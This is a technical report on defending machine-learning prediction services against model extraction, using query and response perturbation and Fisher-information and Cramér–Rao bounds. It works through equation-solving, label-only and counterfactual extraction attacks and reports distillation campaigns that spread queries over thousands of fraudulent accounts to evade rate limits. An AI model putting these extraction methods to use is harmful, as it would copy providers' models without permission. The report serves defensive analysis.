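# Defences against model extraction through query perturbation and information bounds

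## What an attacker sends, receives and wants

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model's parameters or behaviour by sending it queries and using the responses. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats it as a separate class of threat and adds that a copy helps with further attacks, such as recovering the original's training data or crafting inputs that fool it. The attacker uses the same interface as paying customers, so a provider cannot close it without losing their business. Some defences therefore leave it open and limit how much each answer reveals about the model, usually by adding noise to the query or the answer. Methods from statistics and information theory can then bound how well any attacker could do.

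### The service and its responses

A prediction service runs a target model on the provider's computers and lets outsiders use it over the internet. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, the numbers set by training. A user sends a query x and receives a response y, while θ stays on the provider's computers. In a bank's credit model, x might contain an applicant's income and debts, and y might be an estimate of the chance of default.

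The form of the response matters a great deal to an attacker. A service may return only a label ("will default"), a score rounded to a couple of decimals, or the probability of every possible label. Some return logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities in its last step. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined the commercial services of the day and found that all but one returned confidence scores along with the label. BigML gave its scores to 5 decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits.

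A caller may be able to observe more than the text a language model returns. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also lists the log-probabilities of the most likely next words, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and response times. Providers can also withhold part of the output. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users of the company's models normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools, but not the full reasoning.

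### Parameter recovery and functional copying

In parameter recovery, the attacker wants the values of θ themselves, while in functional copying, the attacker wants a model that gives similar outputs, whatever its parameters. An attacker who has the exact parameters and knows the architecture, i.e. the formula that uses them, also has a functional copy. But a functional copy does not necessarily reveal the original parameters, because quite different parameter values can produce the same outputs.

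How good a functional copy has to be depends on its use. Tramèr and colleagues measure how often the copy and the target disagree, both on test data that resemble the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from all possible inputs. An attacker who only wants predictions on ordinary inputs can tolerate disagreement on inputs that no customer would send.

The motives are mostly commercial. A user who expects to need many predictions can extract the model and run the copy instead of paying for queries, and the provider then loses fees it hoped would cover its training costs. A spammer may want a copy of a spam filter to test messages in private until one gets through. Exact parameters are more valuable when the model contains training data. For example, the formula for kernel logistic regression, a type of classifier, includes some of the training examples, and Tramèr and colleagues extracted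 approximations of individual handwritten digits from one such model.

Customers pay for a large language model's behaviour. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic, it can deliver powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. This kind of copying does not require Claude's weights.

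### What the attacker knows and can afford

Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe a range from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about the model's design, to attackers who know part of its architecture or parameters. Knowledge of the training data varies in the same way, and some attackers have similar data from the same field. Attackers who don't know the design can often work it out. On Amazon's service, for example, Tramèr and colleagues guessed details missing from the documentation and tested their guesses with successive extraction attempts.

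An attacker may also know the defence. An adaptive attacker uses this knowledge to adjust the queries or the training of the copy. Providers can seldom assume that an attacker knows less, because anyone can send the same query twice and check whether the answers differ.

The main limit on all of them is the query budget, the number of queries an attacker can make across all accounts. Price used to be a weak limit. In 2016 Google set a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models whose owners charged for access, and Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction. Language-model services bill by the token (a word or piece of a word) and limit the rate of requests, but rate limits apply to each account, and an attacker can easily get more accounts. The 16 million exchanges with Claude came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic found one proxy network, a reseller of access, that ran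 more than 20,000 at the same time. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes companies that spread their requests over several providers and resellers to avoid detection by any one of them. A provider that calculates the budget per account may therefore underestimate it by a factor of thousands.

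The query budget matters for functional copying as much as for parameter recovery. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a copy's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training.

### Solving a linear model exactly

Suppose the target computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β, with two weights and an intercept. The provider's values are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.5, and the attacker knows the formula but none of the values. Three queries are enough:

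- The query (0, 0) returns 0.5, which is β.
- The query (1, 0) returns 2.5. Subtracting β leaves w₁ = 2.
- The query (0, 1) returns −0.5. Subtracting β leaves w₂ = −1.

The d weights and the intercept are d + 1 unknowns, and each noiseless response gives one linear equation in them. The attacker can therefore recover them all from d + 1 responses exactly when the vectors (x, 1), each query with a 1 appended, are linearly independent. For d = 2, this means that the three query points must not lie on one line. If the attacker had sent (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the responses would have been 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The third response follows from the first two, so the attacker would know only that β = 0.5 and w₁ + w₂ = 1.

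Logistic regression, a standard classifier for yes-or-no questions, can be extracted the same way. It passes the linear sum through σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and returns a probability p. An attacker can recover the sum by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). For the three queries above, the service would return 0.6225, 0.9241 and 0.3775, from which the attacker recovers 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, up to rounding.

Tramèr and colleagues introduced this equation-solving attack against commercial prediction services and ran it on logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with their targets on every tested input, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The attack would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. Neural networks needed more queries because their equations are not linear. For a small network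 with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that matched it on 99.96 per cent of test inputs.

Coarser responses hinder the attack. If the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the attacker in the example receives 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38 and computes w₁ ≈ 1.95, w₂ ≈ −0.98 and β ≈ 0.49, all within 2.4 per cent of their true values. In the 2016 experiments on classifiers with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, though it remained far better than an attack that used labels alone.

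Returning only labels makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it. Against the same yes-or-no classifiers, an older method that searches for points on the boundary between the two labels needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as equation solving. That many queries cost roughly a dollar at Google's minimum price. Labels also don't determine the scale of θ, since doubling all three parameters in the example changes no label.

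An explanation can reveal more than a score does. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, study services that return a counterfactual, the smallest change to a query that would flip the decision. Such services matter in banking, where transparency rules favour linear models and customers may want to know what would have got them the loan. If the service measures the change by straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough to determine the decision boundary. In the example, the counterfactual for the query (1, 0) is the point (0, 0.5). The boundary must pass through that point at a right angle to the line from (1, 0), which fixes the boundary and so gives θ, again up to scale. With some other distance measures, the attacker needs up to d + 1 counterfactuals.

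### Defences and utility loss

Providers have five broad ways to respond. Query perturbation changes the input before the target model processes it. Response perturbation changes the output before the user receives it, and rounding is its mildest form. Detection involves looking for accounts or query patterns that reveal an attacker. A provider can also make querying more expensive or difficult through prices, limits and bans. Finally, marking the model, for example with a hidden watermark that a copy inherits, may let the owner prove later where the copy came from, but it doesn't prevent extraction.

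In practice, defenders combine these methods. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend both detecting extraction and subtly changing the responses sent to suspected copiers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists usage caps, account bans, billing for blocked queries and a classifier that blocks extraction attempts. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that the company's new methods cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the company's figure for false alarms as below 0.1 per cent.

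Detection and higher costs mainly reduce the number of useful responses an attacker collects. Perturbation makes each response less useful to whoever receives it, so it can offer some protection against an undetected attacker. This report covers query perturbation and response perturbation.

These defences also add error to the responses that honest customers receive, and the average of that error is called the utility loss. Customers get the served function, which maps each query to a response with the noise or rounding included. In the logistic example, rounding to two decimals moves the three probabilities by 0.003 on average. Rounding to one decimal moves them by 0.023, and the attacker then computes w₁ ≈ 1.79, w₂ ≈ −0.81 and β ≈ 0.41. The weights are off by 10 and 19 per cent, which may or may not be enough to spoil the copy, and a lender who ranks applicants by score has lost most of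 the ranking. A service that returned the same answer to every query would reveal nothing, but it would be useless to customers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) describes the general trade-off, in which the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate.

### The argument from limited information

The case for perturbation as a principled defence, and not just a nuisance to attackers, is that each response carries a limited amount of information about θ, and several responses together carry at most the sum of those amounts. Capping both the information per response and the number of responses therefore caps what any attacker can learn, whatever their method or computing power.

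Counting gives a crude bound. Suppose θ is equally likely to be any of 2³⁰ candidates, roughly the number for three parameters with three significant digits each. A yes-or-no label has two possible values, so n labels can distinguish at most 2ⁿ candidates, and an attacker needs at least 30 labels to be certain of θ. With only 20, the chance of identifying θ is at most 1 in 1,024, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier responses. If the model instead returns a score from 0 to 1 rounded to two decimals, each response has 101 possible values and the minimum falls to 5 queries.

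Real defences use random noise and real attackers accept approximate answers, so analysing them takes finer measures than the exact versions. Fisher information, which describes how sharply the distribution of a response depends on θ, leads to a lower bound on the error of an attacker's estimate. Mutual information measures the average number of bits that the responses reveal. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that the usual privacy guarantees for training data do not prevent extraction. For example, a learning algorithm that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover the zeros. They suggested that a better target would be a guarantee that no query lets an attacker distinguish between neighbouring values of θ, but they left open how to achieve it and what it would sacrifice.

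Each step of the argument depends on a condition. Without noise or rounding, a single response has no useful cap, as the three exact answers above show. Adding the caps for single responses is safe if the service draws fresh noise for every response, and otherwise needs a separate proof. The cap on queries has to cover all of an attacker's accounts, including those the provider has not linked. The bound also concerns θ, whereas a functional copier wants only the served function, which the provider has a strong reason to keep accurate.

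## Fisher information: how much a response reveals about the parameters

Counting candidates works when θ comes from a finite list and each response takes one of a few values. Real parameters vary continuously, and a service that adds random noise can give many different responses to the same query, so θ affects the distribution of responses rather than fixing a single one. Fisher information measures how sharply that distribution changes when θ changes. If a small change in θ makes some responses much more likely and others much less likely, an attacker who sees enough responses can tell the two values apart, but no method of analysis will help if the distribution hardly changes.

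### Definition

Write p(y | x, θ) for the probability, or probability density, of the response y to the query x. The score s is the gradient of its logarithm in θ, a vector with one entry per parameter:

s = ∇ log p(y | x, θ)

If an entry equals 3, raising that parameter by a small amount ε would make the observed response about 1 + 3ε times as likely. Over all the responses that the target might give, the score averages zero, because the probabilities still sum to one after the change. Fisher information is the covariance matrix of the score:

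I(θ) = E[s sᵀ]

For d parameters, the Fisher information I(θ) is a d × d matrix. For a unit vector u, uᵀI(θ)u is the information about a change in θ along u. The matrix also equals minus the average second derivative of log p, so high information corresponds to a sharp peak in the likelihood around the true parameters. Fisher information is a local measure of how easily θ can be distinguished from nearby values, and a provider can compute it at the true θ.

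### Noisy scores and sampled labels

Suppose the service returns y = f_θ(x) + w, where w is normal noise with mean zero and variance σ². The logarithm of the density is −(y − f_θ(x))²/2σ² plus a constant. Let g(x) be the gradient of f_θ(x) in θ. Differentiating gives the score w g(x)/σ², and since w² averages σ²,

I(θ) = g(x)g(x)ᵀ/σ²

If a response contains several numbers with independent noise on each, their gradients form the rows of a matrix J and the formula becomes JᵀJ/σ². Halving σ quadruples the information. In a linear model without an intercept, f_θ(x) = θᵀx and the gradient is x, so one response gives information about θ only in the direction of the query x.

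Now suppose the service runs a logistic regression and draws a label at random, returning 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p). The gradient of p is p(1 − p)x, the score works out as (y − p)x, and the variance of y is p(1 − p), which gives

I(θ) = p(1 − p)xxᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5, where the model rates both outcomes equally likely. In the two-weight credit example of the first section, the query (0, 0) has p = 0.6225 and a factor of 0.235, while the query (1, 0) has p = 0.9241 and a factor of 0.070. Labels for clear-cut cases therefore reveal little, so an attacker learns more by querying borderline ones.

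Returning a sampled label perturbs the response drastically, since the label equals p plus an error with mean zero and variance p(1 − p). If the service instead returned the log-odds with normal noise of σ = 0.1, the Fisher information about the log-odds would be 1/σ² = 100, which is 400 times the maximum of 1/4 for a sampled label. The noisy log-odds would also be more useful to customers by a similar margin.

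### Adding up responses and processing them

When responses are independent, their log-probabilities add, and so do their scores. The products of different responses' scores average to zero, so the Fisher matrix of n responses is the sum of their individual matrices. The lecture text *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) illustrates this with n repeated trials that each succeed with probability p. Their information about p is n/(p(1 − p)), the reciprocal of the variance of the observed success rate.

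An attacker usually picks each query after seeing the earlier responses, so the queries depend on the noise in those responses. The Fisher matrix of the whole exchange is then the expected sum of the matrices for the individual queries, rather than the plain sum. This holds because, given everything the attacker has seen so far, the choice of the next query adds no information about θ, and fresh noise ensures that the score of the next response still averages zero. If the Fisher information in each response is at most some cap, the total from n responses is at most n times that cap, however the attacker adapts.

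Processing a response cannot increase the information it carries about θ. Let z be anything computed from the response y without knowledge of θ, such as a rounded value, an average or a trained copy. Since z adds nothing once y is known, y and z together carry the same information as y alone. That total also equals the information in z plus whatever y adds once z is known, which is zero or more. So z carries at most as much information as y. *Do price trajectory data increase the efficiency of market impact estimation?* (2022) uses this proof for financial data, but the proof is not specific to finance.

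*Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) shows that the inequality holds for the whole matrix, so processing cannot increase the information about any direction in parameter space. Processing loses no information if z is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the distribution of y given z does not depend on θ. With normal noise, the average of many noisy answers to the same query is a sufficient statistic. *Fisher Information and Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) sharpens the inequality by bounding the remaining information in terms of the mutual information between the data before and after processing.

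Processing a response cannot increase its Fisher information about θ, provided the processing does not itself depend on θ. A provider can therefore round a noisy response without revealing more about θ, and no denoising method lets an attacker recover more about θ than the responses contained.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to tell whether one language model derives from another, proves a result about the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a single nonlinear unit, and to a first-order approximation, this gradient carries at least four times as much Fisher information about a weight as the output does. The theorem compares one exact gradient with one exact output at a random input, so it does not cover an attacker who sees only noisy responses. That attacker has to estimate the gradient, for instance by subtracting the answers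 to two queries a distance h apart and dividing by h. With σ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of about 14. A service that returned exact gradients as explanations would lose this protection, and for a linear model it would reveal the parameters directly, because the gradient with respect to the input is θ itself.

### The Cramér–Rao bound

The attacker turns the responses into an estimate θ̂. An estimate is unbiased if its average over the noise equals θ, whatever θ is. For unbiased estimates, the Cramér–Rao bound puts the covariance matrix of θ̂ at or above I(θ)⁻¹, in the sense that the variance in every direction is at least as large. Adding up the variances of all the parameters gives

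E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≥ Tr(I(θ)⁻¹)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Farokhi and Sandberg (2018), in *Ensuring Privacy with Constrained Additive Noise by Minimizing Fisher Information*, use this form to protect the entries of a database. The theorem itself is general and applies to extraction whenever the responses meet its conditions.

In the single-parameter proof, θ̂ is unbiased, so its mean equals θ and the derivative of that mean with respect to θ is 1. This derivative also equals the covariance between θ̂ and the score, so the covariance is 1. The square of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, and the variance of the score is I(θ), so 1 ≤ Var(θ̂) · I(θ).

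The second step swaps a derivative and an average, which fails if the range of possible responses moves with θ, as it does with uniform noise. Uniform noise with variance 0.01 lies between −0.173 and 0.173. An attacker who sends the same query 100 times can use the midpoint between the largest and smallest answers as an estimate, with a variance of about 0.000006. Under normal noise with the same variance, the mean of 100 answers has a variance of 0.0001, the lowest possible for an unbiased estimate. The midpoint is much more precise because the uniform distribution has sharp edges. Farokhi and Sandberg avoid this problem by requiring the noise density to fall to zero at the edge of its range.

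### Ten parameters and a thousand queries

For example, an attacker sends n = 1,000 unit-length queries, spread evenly over all directions, to a linear model with d = 10 weights and no intercept. The service adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each answer. The trace of xxᵀ is the squared length of x, so each response adds 1/σ² = 100 to the trace of the Fisher matrix. The total trace is n/σ² = 100,000 for any choice of 1,000 unit-length queries.

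A bound on the error follows from this trace alone. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of I, which are its amounts of information in d perpendicular directions. Then Tr(I) is the sum of the λᵢ, and Tr(I⁻¹) is the sum of the 1/λᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least (Σ √λᵢ · 1/√λᵢ)² = d². Therefore

Tr(I⁻¹) ≥ d²/Tr(I)

with equality only if all the eigenvalues are the same. In the example, the total squared parameter error is at least d²σ²/n = 0.001. If θ has length 1, that is a typical error of about 3 per cent.

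An attacker can reach this minimum exactly by sending 100 queries along each of the ten coordinate axes. The mean of 100 answers estimates one weight with variance 0.01/100 = 0.0001, and the ten variances sum to 0.001. Splitting the queries unevenly increases the total error, for example to 0.009 with 910 queries on one axis and 10 on each of the others. Zhao and colleagues describe equation-solving attackers as choosing inputs that maximise the information gained per query, but no choice of unit-length queries can give a lower total error here than the even split.

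If the service raised its limit on query length to 10, each response could carry 100 times as much information and the minimum error would fall to 0.00001. For a general model, the provider needs an upper limit on the length of g(x) over all accepted inputs.

The total error can also be large when the error in one parameter is small. An attacker who already knows nine of the weights can use all 1,000 queries to estimate the tenth, with variance 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001. Farokhi and Sandberg show that the squared error in any single parameter is at least 1/Tr(I), even if the attacker knows all the others. In this example the bound is 0.00001, equal to the attacker's variance.

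A functional copier cares about predictions. When customers' queries are also spread evenly over all directions, the copy's squared prediction error averages one-tenth of its total parameter error, or dσ²/n = 0.0001. Each response to a customer has a squared error of σ² = 0.01, so the copy's average squared error is one-hundredth of the service's.

| Queries n | Total squared parameter error (d²σ²/n) | Squared prediction error of the copy (dσ²/n) | Squared error of a served response (σ²) |
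|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

Once n exceeds d, the copy is more accurate than the noisy service. Adding noise does not change this, because σ² multiplies both errors and their ratio is always n/d. To keep copies less accurate than the service, a provider of this model would have to stop every attacker at ten queries.

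### Biased estimates and prior knowledge

Attackers have no reason to insist on unbiased estimates. One who ignores the responses and always guesses θ̂ = 0 has no variance at all. Suppose the estimate averages m(θ), and let D be the matrix of derivatives of m in θ. The Cramér–Rao bound becomes

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≥ Tr(D I(θ)⁻¹ Dᵀ) + ‖m(θ) − θ‖²

The first term is a lower bound on the variance, and the second is the squared bias. For the constant guess, D is zero, so only the squared bias remains.

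A little bias can reduce the attacker's error. Suppose the attacker in the example knows that θ has length 1 and shrinks the unbiased estimate slightly towards zero. The best shrinkage reduces the total squared error from 0.001 to 0.000999 after 1,000 queries, and from 0.1 to 0.091 after only 10. Bias helps most when the attacker has few responses, which is when a provider would most like to rely on the bound.

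This version offers no guarantee on its own, since the attacker chooses the bias. The Bayesian version removes the difficulty by treating θ as a draw from a prior distribution π(θ), which represents what the attacker knew beforehand, and averaging the error over it. Every estimate, biased or unbiased, then satisfies

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≥ Tr((I_prior + E[I(θ)])⁻¹)

where I_prior = E[∇ log π(θ) ∇ log π(θ)ᵀ] measures how sharply the prior is concentrated. Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024), in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, apply this bound in federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. The secret there is the training data. They simplify the bound to d²/(E[Tr I] + dλ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of I_prior. The prior must have a differentiable density, and at the edge of its range the product of density and bias must fall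 to zero. A list of candidate models doesn't qualify, and for that case the counting argument is the right one.

In the example, an attacker who believes that each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.1 has prior information of 10 per weight. One evenly spread query adds 1/(dσ²) = 10 per weight on average, so this prior provides as much information as a single query. If the attacker has a closely related model and knows each weight to within a standard deviation of 0.01, the prior provides as much information as 1,000 queries and halves the minimum error to 0.0005. A provider whose model is a light adaptation of a public one should expect such attackers.

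### Exact answers and hard labels

As σ shrinks, the information grows without limit and the minimum error goes to zero, so the bound offers no protection for exact answers.

Some analyses include noise that exists only in the mathematics. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) studies how much a network's intermediate values reveal about a user's input. The network is deterministic, so the analysis adds normal noise to its output to obtain the formula JᵀJ/σ². The result can rank networks by how much they leak, but it holds as a guarantee only if the deployed system adds that noise, because otherwise σ is only a value the analyst chose.

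Fisher information fails in a different way for hard labels. Suppose the service returns 1 if θᵀx is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 is then either 0 or 1, so its derivative in θ is zero except at the jump where θᵀx = 0, where it does not exist. Applying the formula mechanically gives zero information and hence an infinite error, which is wrong. For example, if a service reports whether x exceeds a secret threshold between 0 and 1, an attacker can halve the remaining interval with every query and locate the threshold to within one part in a million after 20 queries. The counting bound from the first section handles this case correctly.

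Adding noise before computing the label makes the label's probability a smooth function of the parameters again. Suppose the service adds normal noise to the score θᵀx and reports only the sign. For a query exactly on the boundary, the label retains 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the Fisher information in the noisy score. This falls to 13 per cent for a query two standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, and to less than 0.001 per cent at five standard deviations.

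Randomised labels can also reveal the scale of θ, which hard labels hide. In the credit example, doubling the parameters raises the chance of a 1 at the query (0, 0) from 62 to 73 per cent, and an attacker can measure that difference by repeating the query. This doesn't contradict the rule about processing, because the service draws the random label from p, not from the hard label.

### Parameters that no query can identify

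A Fisher matrix is singular if the information is zero in some direction. Moving θ slightly in that direction leaves the distribution of responses unchanged, at least to first order, and no unbiased estimate of θ has finite variance. A singular matrix is usually a sign that θ is not locally identifiable, meaning that some nearby parameter values give the same distribution of responses.

Sometimes the Fisher matrix is singular because of the choice of queries. The first section's three points on a line were an example, and n responses of one number each can never give information about more than n directions. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) describes a similar problem for a controller that learns about the system it steers. If the controller always follows the optimal linear rule, its data leave the Fisher matrix singular. To learn about the missing directions, it has to deviate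 from the rule and lose some performance. An extraction attacker can vary the queries without any such loss.

In other cases the redundancy lies in the model, and no query can remove it. Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The smallest example is f(x) = v · max(0, wx). For every positive x, it returns 6x whether w = 2 and v = 3, w = 1 and v = 6, or w = 200 and v = 0.03. At w = 2 and v = 3, with the query x = 1 and σ = 0.1, the Fisher matrix for (w, v) has rows (900, 600) and (600, 400). Its determinant is zero, and it stays zero if the query is repeated a million times, because that multiplies the whole matrix by a million.

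The same freedom exists at every hidden neuron of a larger ReLU network. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by that number leaves the outputs unchanged. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that this accounts for all the unavoidable redundancy if the input and every hidden layer are at least two wide. The maximum rank of the matrix of output gradients is then the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 neurons and one output has 241 parameters, so at most 221 directions are identifiable.

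Some networks have more redundancy than that. Grillo and Montúfar construct parameter settings where further continuous changes leave the function unchanged even though no neuron is superfluous. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls such changes hidden symmetries. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give an example where the redundancy depends on the value of θ. For logistic regression with a single input, the Fisher matrix is invertible as long as the input varies. Adding an outer weight and an intercept turns the model into a one-neuron network, whose Fisher matrix is singular whenever the weight on the input is zero.

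Reordering the neurons of a layer also preserves the function, but it produces isolated solutions and doesn't make the Fisher information matrix singular. The same is true of sign flips in tanh networks. According to classical results reviewed in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), reordering and sign flips are the only parameter changes that preserve the function of a tanh network.

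None of this hinders an attacker who only wants to copy the model's behaviour. In the two-parameter example, the attacker can set w = 1 and estimate v alone. A thousand noisy responses to x = 1 give an estimate of v close to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the copy returns almost exactly 6x. Attacks that target the weights search for the inputs at which neurons switch on or off, and they also recover the weights only up to the order and scale of the neurons.

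Rescaling also makes the trace of the Fisher matrix a poor measure of protection for neural networks. With w = 2 and v = 3, the trace for one response to x = 1 is 1,300. With w = 200 and v = 0.03, it is 4,000,000, although the responses are identical. A provider could therefore change d²/Tr(I) by a factor of thousands without changing what an attacker sees.

A defender can also make the matrix singular on purpose. In *ModShift* (Kherani and Mitra, 2025), many devices train a secret model together while an eavesdropper listens to all their updates. Each device computes a number from its update, adds it to every coordinate of that update, and sends the number to the server over a secret channel. A suitable number gives the eavesdropper's Fisher matrix an eigenvalue of zero, which makes it singular. In a simulated regression with 60 weights and 100 devices, the eavesdropper ended up with a clearly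 wrong model.

The guarantee is limited because the shift is the same for every coordinate, which leaves the differences between coordinates unchanged apart from channel noise. An eavesdropper who knows the scheme therefore lacks only one number, the common offset of the 60 weights, and could probably estimate it from a few labelled examples. A prediction service cannot use the scheme, because the attacker is a customer and receives the same correction as other customers.

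### A bound on predictions

For functional copying, the quantity to estimate is the answer f_θ(x) to a new query x. The Cramér–Rao bound for an unbiased prediction ŷ is

Var(ŷ) ≥ g(x)ᵀ I(θ)⁻¹ g(x)

This bound combines how strongly the answer depends on each parameter with how well the earlier responses determined that parameter. If I(θ) is singular, a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions with some information, can replace the inverse, provided the new answer does not depend on the directions with no information. Rescaling a ReLU network meets this condition because it never changes an answer. In the two-parameter example, the bound for x = 1 after 1,000 responses is σ²/n = 0.00001, whether the provider stores the weights as (2, 3) or as (200, 0.03).

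There is a simple average if the attacker's queries come from the same distribution as the customers'. Let r be the number of directions in which the parameters affect the answers to such queries. For large n, the average bound is approximately

rσ²/n

In the linear example, r = d = 10 and the result is 0.0001, as before. For the ReLU network with 241 parameters, r is at most 221. Redundant parameters make exact parameter recovery impossible, but they lower the minimum error for an attacker who copies only the function, because there are fewer quantities to learn. The comparison with the service still holds, since the bound falls below the customers' error of σ² once n exceeds r.

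For nonlinear models, this is only a guide. The bound describes small errors around the true θ, which training may not get close to. For a very large network, n may be far smaller than r. The formula then rules out accurate unbiased predictions, but an attacker who starts from another trained model has substantial prior knowledge and can make biased ones.

A Bayesian version, van Trees' inequality, covers such attackers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* presents it for any smooth function of the parameters. For a single prediction, it reads

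E[(ŷ − f_θ(x))²] ≥ E[g(x)]ᵀ (I_prior + E[I(θ)])⁻¹ E[g(x)]

The bound can be much too low because it averages the gradient over the prior before squaring it. If increasing a parameter raises the answer under some plausible values of θ and lowers it under others, the two effects cancel in the average.

### When the secret is data

Much of the literature uses the Fisher information matrix to protect data rather than model parameters. Farokhi and Sandberg protect a database, Chen and colleagues protect training data, and Deng and colleagues protect the input that a user sends. All three treat the data x as the secret and take the matrix's derivatives with respect to x, whereas for model extraction they have to be taken with respect to the parameters θ.

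In the linear model, where the response is θᵀx plus noise, the information about the parameters is xxᵀ/σ² and the information about the query is θθᵀ/σ². If all the weights are close to zero, the response reveals almost nothing about the query, but just as much about the weights as it would if they were large. A noise level that protects users' inputs may therefore do little to protect the model. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) discusses formulas that compute σ from a desired limit on leakage, all of which use the derivative with respect to the input.

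In a smaller group of works, including *ModShift* and *SparseLock* (2023), the secret is the system itself. *SparseLock* deals with neural networks in hardware accelerators and states the Cramér–Rao bound with a layer's parameters as θ. *A Model Randomization Approach to Statistical Parameter Privacy* (2021) reports earlier work on a controller that hides a machine's dynamics from an observer of its states and inputs. When privacy was measured by Fisher information, the best filter in that work added normally distributed noise that depended on the machine's state. The adversaries in these works are not paying customers of a prediction service.

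The mathematics is the same whatever the unknown quantity represents, so it applies to extraction, but the favourable trade-offs may not carry over. *Privacy-Preserving Cramér-Rao Lower Bound* (2025) limits the Fisher matrix for some sensitive data and examines how precisely a legitimate user can still estimate a different quantity. Similarly, a database server can publish an accurate average while hiding the individual entries. An attacker who wants to copy a model's function is after the same function that customers use, so the defender has no separate quantity to hide. A user's input may also pass through the system only once, whereas θ is the same for every query, so each new response adds to the information about it.

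## Noise designed to keep Fisher information low

The examples so far used normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A provider could use any other distribution, and two distributions that add the same average squared error to customers' results can reveal quite different amounts about θ. The design problem is to find the noise distribution with the least Fisher information for a given utility loss.

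### The best noise for a given variance

Suppose that the service returns y = f_θ(x) + w, where the noise w has density γ and does not depend on θ. The Fisher information of the response is then

I(θ) = J g(x)g(x)ᵀ, with J = ∫ γ′(w)²/γ(w) dw

J depends only on the noise, and the gradient g(x) depends only on the model and the query. A provider can therefore choose a noise shape that makes J small without looking at the model. For normal noise, J = 1/σ².

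Farokhi and Sandberg posed the problem of designing noise that keeps Fisher information low for a trusted server that answers questions about a database. They minimise the trace of the Fisher information matrix I, which is a convex function of the noise density, so any density that satisfies the conditions for a minimum is a global minimum. Ideally they would maximise the Cramér–Rao bound, Tr(I⁻¹), but that problem is not convex, and the nonlinear partial differential equation that its solutions must satisfy may also have non-optimal solutions. Minimising Tr(I) does raise a lower limit on Tr(I⁻¹), namely d²/Tr(I), where d is the dimension of I. Without a restriction on the noise, the optimal variance would be infinite, so they either cap the variance or add it to the objective with a weight.

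Under a cap on the variance, normal noise is optimal. Integration by parts shows that the product of w and γ′(w)/γ(w) averages −1 for any smooth density, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

J · Var(w) ≥ 1

Equality requires γ′/γ to be proportional to w, which is true only of the normal density. Farokhi (2019), in *Taking a Lesson from Quantum Particles for Statistical Data Privacy*, presents the inequality as a counterpart of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle because less information requires more error. Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, is the usual choice in differential privacy, but it has J = 2/Var(w), so it reveals twice as much as normal noise of equal variance.

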